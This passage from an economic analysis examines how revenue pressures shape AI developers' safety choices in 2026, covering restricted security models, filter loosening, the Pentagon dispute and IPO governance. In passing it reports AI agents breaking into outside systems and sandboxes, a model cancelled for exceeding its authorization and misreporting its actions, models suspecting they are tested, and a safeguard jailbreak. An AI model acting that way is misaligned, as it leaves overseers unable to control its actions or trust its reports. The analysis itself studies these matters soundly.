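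The claim that businesses pay for reliability because they bear the losses from mistakes is weaker when employees recommend the product to their employer. An employee who recommends Claude usually doesn't bear the losses from a leak, and may prefer the assistant that is quickest, most pleasant or least likely to refuse. The employer's security staff can still reject it, but once hundreds of employees use and like a product, their employer will find it harder to choose another on safety grounds.

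It also means that some of the harm falls on consumers, while most of the money comes from businesses. If someone becomes emotionally dependent on Claude at home, the harm never appears in an employer's accounts, and that person may be especially keen to recommend Claude at work. The New Republic notes that Anthropic warns of particular risks to minors, and of capabilities that it may discover only after releasing a model. Consumers would then be among the first to encounter those capabilities.

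Business customers give Anthropic one strong reason to protect consumers, because a widely reported death or scandal involving Claude could scare off employers who spend far more than any subscriber. If a harmful consumer feature brought in $50 million a year but had a 1% chance of causing a scandal that cost $10 billion in business sales, its expected cost would be $100 million, and Anthropic would do better without it. A company that sold only to consumers would have less revenue at risk. This incentive protects people from harms that make the news, but much less from harms that neither they nor their employers notice.

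## How revenue affects the release of new capabilities

Whether a company can sell a dangerous capability depends partly on how well it knows its customers. A model that can find and exploit security flaws in software would help a bank repair its systems, but it would also help a criminal break into them. A company with a few hundred large customers can check who they are and sell the capability to some of them, but one with a billion anonymous users has to either release it to everyone or block it for everyone.

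### What it costs to know a customer

A company that cares only about profit gives a customer the capability when:

extra profit from the customer > cost of checking the customer + (chance of serious misuse × cost of the misuse to the company)

Suppose, with invented figures, that serious misuse would cost the company $1 billion. Checking a business costs $5,000 a year and leaves a one-in-100,000 chance each year that the business will misuse the capability or let someone steal access to it. That risk adds $10,000 a year in expected cost, so the company gains from every approved customer that brings in more than $15,000 of extra profit a year. With 200 such customers, it can expect an average of one serious misuse every 500 years.

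Now suppose the company gives the capability to a billion people without checking them, and one in 10 million causes serious misuse each year. It can expect 100 cases a year, costing $100 billion in total, or $100 per user. Few people would pay that much extra for a chatbot that can break into computers, and the company can't spend $5,000 checking someone who pays $240 a year, so it will block the capability for everyone.

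A company loses few sales by blocking the capability itself, because most consumers never wanted it. It loses more when the filter mistakenly blocks harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about a bug in her own code.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both kinds of customers, so they sell public and restricted versions of closely related models. For example, OpenAI says its public model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of requests typical of security researchers, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built on Sol for approved customers, complied with 95%. TechRadar could not verify these figures, which it reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

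A company can also sell the results of a capability without giving customers unrestricted use of it. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether the customer fixes them. Since November 2026 it has run on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that Anthropic otherwise restricts, and business customers can use Claude Security without going through the checks for direct access to the model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

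Checks on customers don't catch everyone. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that how well it verifies customers depends on how they buy access, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The prospectus also describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The table shows who could use the main models that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted in 2026. Prices are per million tokens of input and output.

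| Model | Who could use it | Price | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organizations, later about 150 more | $25 / $125 | Succeeded by Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The public, with risky functions blocked | $10 / $50 | Fable 5.2, at $8 / $40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Approved organizations | $10 / $50 | Mythos 5.2, at $8 / $40, still restricted |
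| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Paying users and developers, with advanced cyber functions blocked | $10 / $50 | GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | No customers | Never on sale | GPT-6.2 Astra released instead |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | Selected security teams | Subsidized for some public services | Opening to more approved teams |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, after a leak revealed the model in March. It offered the model only for defensive security work, by invitation, through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) put the number of organizations at around 40, while LLM Stats, a website that tracks AI models, counted 12 partners and 40 others. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. It wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

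LLM Stats reports that Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs before release, did not require the restriction. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing customers this way makes sense if the aim is to protect the public, although organizations that important also tend to have large budgets.

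The restriction probably delayed some revenue, but outsiders can only guess how much. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the first public model of its class. Anthropic earned about $8 billion in nine weeks at its average pace for that quarter. If a public release would have raised sales by 5% (an invented figure), the restriction delayed about $400 million. Anthropic also gave participants $100 million in credits, so it was partly giving the model away. But its revenue more than doubled that quarter without a public release, and it may not have had the chips to serve many more customers.

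### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic had said that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale just over a week before the release.

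Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. In Fable, separate programs called classifiers check requests and block high-risk security tasks, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. When they block a request, Anthropic answers it with an older model, so the customer still gets a response and Anthropic presumably still gets paid. Outside the blocked fields, Fable performs almost as well as Mythos. On a test of scientific work reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The arrangement makes commercial sense because Anthropic can sell nearly all of the model's value to everyone.

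It also depends on the classifiers working. Within a week of the launch, the American government invoked export controls because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, and Anthropic took both models offline. Anthropic called the flaws that the jailbreak exposed minor and said rival models could find them without a jailbreak. It had an interest in playing down the danger in June, and its critics say it had an interest in exaggerating it in April. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said withdrawing the models hurt defenders as well as attackers.

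The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable. It also restored Mythos for a set of American organizations after the government approved. Anthropic has since relaxed Fable's filters at least three times. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, the first change made Fable 5's biology safeguards block far fewer harmless requests. The second came in September, in response to complaints that the model still refused too many legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on security. In early tests of Fable 5.2 in November, security blocks fell by another 60% or so and biology blocks by another 40%. If the measures are comparable, the September and November changes together removed about nine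 in ten of the biology blocks that remained after the first change.

Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, which may be true. If 10 of every 100 blocked requests came from attackers, a better classifier could block only 45 requests and still catch all 10, but a weaker one could also block 45 and miss most of the attackers' requests. Outsiders would need to run the same attacks against both versions and count how many got through to tell which happened.

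Large customers also affected how closely Anthropic monitors Mythos. By default, Anthropic stores Mythos conversations for 30 days to look for misuse, which some businesses won't accept. It is building a system that runs the monitoring on the customer's own computers. Until that is ready, some approved security customers who were already exempt from data storage can keep their exemption. Anthropic knows who these customers are, which makes up for some of the lost protection, but it can't review their past conversations if it later learns that one of them was hacked.

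### GPT-6 Astra and its cyber version

OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra but sold the rest widely. In August, before the model's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra could write working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and paused some work on it. Around the same time, the company gave more companies access to its older security models through its Daybreak programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

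OpenAI began Astra's public launch on 3 September with a limited set of organizations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI built the model to refuse advanced security tasks. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work. That same week, Anthropic was loosening Fable's filters. Each company was responding to its most recent problem. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, while Anthropic was facing complaints about refusals.

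OpenAI says in The Paypers that its growth sped up after Astra's launch, so it seems to have kept most of the revenue despite holding back the security functions. Those functions were probably worth little compared with everything else Astra could do.

In November, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected customers of Daybreak's upper tier, Daybreak Red. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were already using it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI says the model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, which runs most servers, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a report that this work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. If these figures are right,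 an attacker with the same access could have found serious flaws cheaply. Independent checks of OpenAI's results are still limited.

OpenAI is also spending $1 billion to subsidize access for public bodies and essential services. This subsidy and Anthropic's credits suggest that neither company treats restricted security models mainly as a way to charge high prices. The spending may still be a good investment if the recipients become regular customers.

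Some security researchers think the limits are too tight. They argue that defenders in the lower Daybreak tier are at a disadvantage against attackers who download open models and remove the safeguards. The objection is serious because a restriction prevents harm only while attackers can't get something similar elsewhere. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. The gap may be longer for hacking skills, but a restriction that begins in April could lose much of its value by autumn.

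When OpenAI gives a model a high danger rating, it now blocks parts of the model rather than withholding it from the public. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Astra is also its first public model rated "High" for the ability to speed up AI development. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model is available on the $20 ChatGPT Plus plan, with more monitoring and stricter filters.

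### The release OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Checking customers does little to reduce this danger, because it comes from the model rather than the user. An honest bank could ask an agent to fix one program and find that it had changed another. OpenAI could have offered 6.1 to a few businesses able to supervise it closely, but it could not have safely sold the model to any group of customers without that supervision.

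The decision cost OpenAI less than cancelling a whole product line would have, because the company kept selling GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. If the withheld 6.1 model would have added $5 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue (an invented figure) for the roughly six weeks before 6.2 replaced it, the company gave up about $580 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, although it had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year. The missing model may have contributed to this, but so may OpenAI's price cuts and competition from Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

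OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses don't want agents that exceed their instructions, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have driven customers away. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a model that might harm its own customers, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a model that was dangerous only to other people.

OpenAI could show that it fixed the fault by publishing how often 6.1 and 6.2 exceeded their instructions on the same tests. It published such a comparison for GPT-6 Cyber, which went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without special safety instructions, while its predecessor did so in 5.51%.

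### Danger, scarce chips, publicity or copying

A company might restrict a model for reasons other than the danger it cites. Each reason would likely lead to different restrictions, lifted at a different time.

| Main reason | What the company would restrict | When it would relax |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Functions that could do serious harm | Safeguards improve, or attackers can get the same capability elsewhere |
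| Scarce chips | Heavy use of any kind | Chips become available or answers become cheaper |
| Publicity | Whatever makes the model sound powerful | Attention fades or a public launch would attract more |
| Fear of copying | Anything a rival could learn from | The company has a newer model, or copying becomes harder |

A chip shortage may have contributed to the restriction in April. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before it, so it was probably expensive to run. Anthropic released Fable 5 at 60% below that price, which roughly fits a company that had been waiting for costs to fall. But a company short of chips would normally sell to the highest bidders, whereas Anthropic chose customers whose software many people depended on and gave them credits.

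A chip shortage is a weaker explanation for the later pairing, in which Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone but Mythos 5.2 only to approved organizations. The two are the same model at the same price, so an answer of a given length should take about as much computing from either.

One possible explanation for holding back a model is publicity. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making its products sound so good that they are dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Claims of danger do attract attention, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. There is a precedent in GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019, when Amodei still worked there, because people might use it to produce convincing fake text.

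But a claim that attracts attention can still be true. The best evidence that these claims weren't just publicity comes from people who had to fix the flaws. Mozilla rated as high severity 81 of the flaws that OpenAI's model found in the Firefox browser. A Mozilla engineer also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in successive searches. Mozilla benefits from early access and may not want to offend its suppliers, but it would gain little by inventing flaws in its own product. Anthropic also kept Mythos restricted for more than seven months, long after the restriction had stopped being news.

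Copying is a concern for both companies. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic strengthened its protection against distillation in the 5.2 models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. But anyone can buy Fable's coding and business work, and a rival would learn a great deal from it. If Anthropic restricted models mainly to prevent copying, it would have held back much more than security and biology capabilities.

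Danger therefore best explains the split between Fable and Mythos, though costs probably contributed to the original restriction. Since June, the government may also have been a reason. Anthropic needed official approval before it restored Mythos 5, so part of its later caution may reflect what regulators would allow rather than its own choice.

Records of rejected applicants would help show why Anthropic restricts Mythos. If it turned away rich companies with weak security while its chips stood idle, danger would be the likely reason. The checks would look more like a sales process if it approved almost anyone who could pay. Anthropic's response when an open model matches Mythos at finding flaws will provide more evidence, because restricting Mythos would then protect the public much less, and a company worried mainly about danger would have less reason to continue.

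### The pressure to keep releasing

Anthropic tells investors that new models drive customers' use and therefore its revenue. In its prospectus, it describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", Wang and Soni report for Reuters. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic said his call was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

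Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough estimate of the financial pressure to release new models. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 14% a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, delaying the entire release schedule by a month would make revenue about 12% lower than it would otherwise have been, or nearly $700 million a month at the third-quarter pace. The true figure is probably lower, because existing models also attract new customers.

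Overlapping releases also reduce the revenue a company loses by delaying any one model, because customers can buy another in the meantime. Anthropic put off the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, The Indian Express (2026) reports. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without safeguards and without paying. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds that Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

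The disclosure is fairly reliable, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic put safety ahead of profit. Stolen weights could help a hostile government or criminals, but a company that cared only about money would also want to prevent the theft and might have accepted the same delay. Anthropic's decision to suspend some security tests and higher-risk training after its models broke into outside systems protected other organizations more directly than the delay did.

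Frequent releases leave less time for testing. CBS News reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Testing is also becoming harder. Compared with every other recent Claude model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic released both anyway, after three outside organizations tested them and it judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low.

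OpenAI faces similar pressure. It released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, at the same price per token as Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra beats Fable on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. When customers can compare products this directly, a company that holds back a better model for a few months risks losing them to a rival.

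### Meta and Google

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it loses few direct sales when it delays a model. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The same delay would have cost far more for Anthropic, which gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI. Meta may have been just as sincere, but it gave up less, so its decision is weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety.

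Advertising also gives Meta less reason to build a restricted version. Few of its users pay for access to a model, so it has little to gain from vetting them and selling a dangerous capability to those who pass. It can wait, but when it releases a model in its apps, it has to choose safeguards that work for billions of people.

Google's advertising profits can support a delay, and it could offer a restricted model to its cloud division's many large customers. It announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September with restricted initial access. About a month later, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that Argon was still in its evaluation period. He suspected that it was no match for Opus 5.5, because otherwise people would have heard about it "very loudly". If he is right, Google had little to lose by delaying a wider release.

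Google can't wait indefinitely to release new capabilities, because people who get better answers from a rival's chatbot may use Google's search engine less. Google earned about $82 billion from advertising in the third quarter. If a weak model reduced that revenue by even 1%, Google would lose about $800 million a quarter, even if it had never planned to sell access to the model.

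## When a safety posture survives competition

A company can absorb the cost of one delayed release. Keeping up a costly safety posture for years is harder, because the costs recur and less careful rivals can spend what they save on better products or lower prices. The posture is commercially viable if the company can keep it up without running out of money or losing its market to those rivals. That requires:

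extra revenue from trust + expected losses avoided + slack allowed by owners ≥ direct safety cost + revenue lost to less careful rivals

Slack is profit the owners are willing to give up. Both revenue terms are net of computing costs, because a company that loses a customer also stops paying for the computing that customer used.

Suppose, using invented figures, that for every $100 of revenue a company's safety posture earns $4 from customers who trust it more and avoids $4 in expected losses from lawsuits, accidents and scandals. The posture costs $6 in staff, testing and computing, and the company loses another $5 to less careful rivals. It gains $8 and loses $11, so its owners have to cover the $3 difference. If they will cover only $2, the company has to find a cheaper posture or abandon the effort. A company that makes $20 of profit on each $100 of revenue can cover the $3 for as long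 as its owners agree, while one that already loses money needs investors willing to fund it.

### Trust, avoided losses and direct costs

Business customers pay for a model that doesn't harm them, but they seem to pay little for safety beyond the minimum they require. Once a company has met that minimum, extra caution brings in less and less revenue.

The losses a company avoids by being careful depend partly on the courts. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organizations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A careful company should be able to defend itself better in such a case, but its own research and public warnings could help the plaintiffs argue that it knew about the danger.

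Direct costs are hard to measure from outside because much safety work also improves the product. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and $35 billion in revenue over the previous twelve months, according to thezvi. If a tenth of those employees worked only on safety and each cost $1 million a year (both figures are invented), they would cost $530 million, or about $1.50 per $100 of revenue. Computing for tests would add to that. Amodei said in November that even more of the company's talent would have to go into checking its systems (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), so the direct cost will probably rise.

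### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the American military shows how much a company can lose by keeping a limit its customer doesn't want. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department that July and was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks.

In September 2025, the two sides began negotiating over Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

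Amodei refused to give up the limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted the military's right to make operational decisions but argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. That argument would weaken as models improve, but the objection to mass surveillance would not, because more reliable models would make surveillance easier.

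The department held that a military can't depend on software whose supplier decides which lawful missions it may support. Its head of research and engineering, Emil Michael, also described Anthropic's limits much more broadly than the company did. He said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The drafts the two sides exchanged would show whose description is more accurate.

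On 27 February 2026, President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The label had previously been associated with foreign adversaries. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in military work. After an early ruling, Thubron explained in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work and that other federal agencies could also keep using it.

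Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them. She held that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind it covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger the law covers, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal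 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation upheld in September remains in force until the court acts.

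If the September ruling stands, any AI company that trains a restriction into a model it sells to the military runs the same risk of losing both the contract and its sales to other military contractors. That gives its rivals a reason to offer models without such limits.

### What the refusal cost and what it brought in

The $200 million military contract was small for Anthropic, about 1.4% of its $14 billion run rate in February, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. The designation cost more because it affected contractors too. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars. No court has confirmed that figure, and a large loss would help Anthropic's case. If it lost $2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, that was about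 $6 for every $100 it earned, close to the $5 in the invented example. Its revenue for those months still grew to $33.2 billion, from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

The refusal also brought in consumers, and Claude rose to the top of the app charts. Replacing each $1 billion of lost annual revenue would take about 4.2 million extra subscribers at $20 a month, before computing costs. If one new user in twenty subscribed, Claude would need more than 80 million new users. The dispute may have helped in other ways, such as by attracting employees or European customers, but outsiders can't put a figure on that.

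Anthropic gave up something valuable in this dispute, explained its reasons beforehand, and kept to its decision when it stood to lose more. The dispute is therefore better evidence of its priorities than the delay of the first Claude. The limits also protected people other than the customer, which customers rarely pay for.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. Anthropic had already given up its other restrictions. It may have expected to lose only the contract, since no American company seems to have received this designation before, according to Thubron. After the designation, giving in would have damaged its reputation with employees and the public. Anthropic was also hard to replace, so it could refuse more safely than a company with a weaker product. The military used its models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC's reporting in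 Freedom Bunker.

### Owners who can accept lower profits

Ordinary shareholders can replace directors who give up too much profit. A public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but shareholders usually still elect them. Anthropic has acknowledged that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the other people their decisions affect.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can have up to five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, receive pay only for their work, and elect four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

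The founders have much more control than their financial stake would give them. Financial Express lists holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 13% of the company. If the founders used their votes to give up $1 billion of profit for safety, they would bear about $130 million of the loss and other shareholders would bear the rest. But they could also use those votes to keep the company growing when other shareholders wanted more caution.

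The Trust is a weaker check than it looks. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that its members are better suited to ensuring good corporate governance than AI safety. Employees have a say through a special class of shares, but many also own ordinary shares and would lose money in a long pause. The Trust will matter more when enough founders have left and their special share expires.

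OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its board. The foundation owns a large stake in the company, so it has more money for its charitable work when OpenAI's value rises. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable interest in the share price.

OpenAI has already shown how such control can fail. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most employees threatened to leave. A board may have the legal right to slow a company down but no practical way to do it if the staff can leave for a rival. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, counts only three companies that have ever given the guardians of a mission power over investors (described in Fortune, 2026). One arrangement failed, another broke down once, and the third is Anthropic's,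 so there are too few cases to predict how well Anthropic's will work.

Advertising pays for AI at Google and Meta, so they have slack without needing a special legal form. One percent of Google's advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $820 million, would have covered Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can accept losses that other shareholders dislike. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists him among the models for Anthropic's share structure.

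But owners can spend spare profits on anything. Meta's advertising profits could have paid for stricter protection of teenagers years before the states sued. Google could use its profits to test a model for longer or to sell it below cost, and selling below cost would make more careful rivals lose more revenue.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and they closed the first day at $97.17. Axios had suggested in June that Anthropic's legal form might lead some investors to pay less. Given the demand for the shares, any such discount was probably small.

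Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the listing, and control stayed with the founders and the Trust. Public shareholders can't force it to release a model, even if they all vote together. Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Investors and the public can hold him to this clear promise, but he did not say what evidence would make Anthropic wait or who would decide that it had waited long enough.

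Shareholders without a majority can still pressure the company by selling. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces what employees earn, which could make them easier for rivals to hire. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year, although The Tech Portal reports that employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day. The pressure may therefore grow during 2027.

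The share price also depends on fast growth. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary by itbb, cites a calculation by the data firm PitchBook that an earlier valuation made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To reach the lower figure in four years, revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year. If it did not grow in one of those years, it would have to grow by about 72% in each of the other three.

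Suppliers put more direct pressure on Anthropic than shareholders do. The company has to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing regardless of how much it uses, according to thezvi. Its total commitments of $895.4 billion would average about $90 billion a year over ten years, which is more than its current revenue. Shareholders can agree to accept lower profits, but the company must still pay its suppliers on time. NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus warns of possible defaults if growth slows, because most of the revenue depends on use while many of the costs are fixed. Anthropic's savings would get it through a pause of some months, but not through years without growth unless its suppliers agreed to change the contracts.

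### Why a lone company may give way

Anthropic once pledged in its scaling policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *The Filing*, published on thesythesis.ai, reports that SaferAI, which rates how companies manage AI risks, lowered Anthropic's score.

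Earlier that month, Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He said the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold each year. He had previously said that Anthropic would lose and cease to exist if it stayed on the sidelines.

Anthropic dropped the pledge three days before Trump announced its removal from the military's supply chain, so within a week it gave up one costly commitment and kept another. This may be because refusing the Pentagon put only a limited part of its revenue at risk, while a pause affects every customer and costs more the longer it lasts. If a company would otherwise double its revenue every year, a year without growth leaves it with half of what it would have had. In the viability condition, that means losing $50 to rivals for every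 $100 of revenue, which neither trust nor generous owners could plausibly make up for.

There is also a safety argument for dropping the pledge. If the most careful company stops while others continue, companies that take fewer precautions will still build dangerous models. The careful company also loses the money, staff and access to advanced models that it needs for safety research. The argument is strong when rivals are close behind and would continue even if the careful company stopped.

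Any company can argue that stopping won't help if its rivals continue, and each company that continues gives the others a reason to do the same. A pledge that applies only when a company is well ahead also gives the least protection in a close race, when companies are most likely to rush. The argument for continuing holds only if the danger is about the same whoever builds the model. If one company's next model could cause a catastrophe, stopping would help even if rivals continued.

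In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Moran, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it wants the rest of the plan to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate AI research, the development Amodei most wants the industry to slow.

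### Agreements between companies

An agreement can stop careful companies from losing revenue to careless ones. Suppose the company in the invented example has one rival of the same size, and customers who leave one go to the other. The table compares each outcome with the one in which both companies are careless, and it leaves out any help from owners.

| Company's gain or loss per $100 of revenue | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
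|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | +$2 | −$3 |
| Company is careless | +$5 | $0 |

Each company earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both are careful than if both are careless. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei described when he explained the delay of the first Claude. An agreement to be careful would let each company gain $2 and pay for its safety posture without help from its owners.

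That result depends on customers spending the extra $4 because they trust AI more. If they are only switching from a less trusted company to a more trusted one, neither company gets the extra $4 when both are equally careful, and each ends up $2 worse off than if both were careless. The companies would then need to raise prices together or persuade their owners to cover the difference.

Each company also has a reason to break the agreement. A company that cheats earns $5 a year instead of $2 until the other finds out and drops its own limits. After that, both earn nothing extra, so the cheater is $2 a year worse off than if it had kept the agreement. If discovery takes one year, these losses cancel the cheater's $3 gain after another year and a half. If discovery takes three years, they take four and a half years to cancel the $9 gain, and a company under pressure may not look that far ahead.

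Embedded evaluators could shorten that time, because a secret training run is harder to hide from people who work in the building. The evaluators would need access to computing records as well as finished models. An agreement would also have to include every company near the frontier, since one outsider could take the customers that the others gave up. Under American competition law, rivals who agree to delay products or raise prices also risk prosecution, even if their purpose is safety, so they might need the government's permission.

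### Liability and regulation

Stricter liability makes caution more profitable by increasing the losses it avoids. If those losses rose from $4 to $7 in the invented example, the careful company would break even without help from its owners. Liability also applies to rivals that have signed no agreement.

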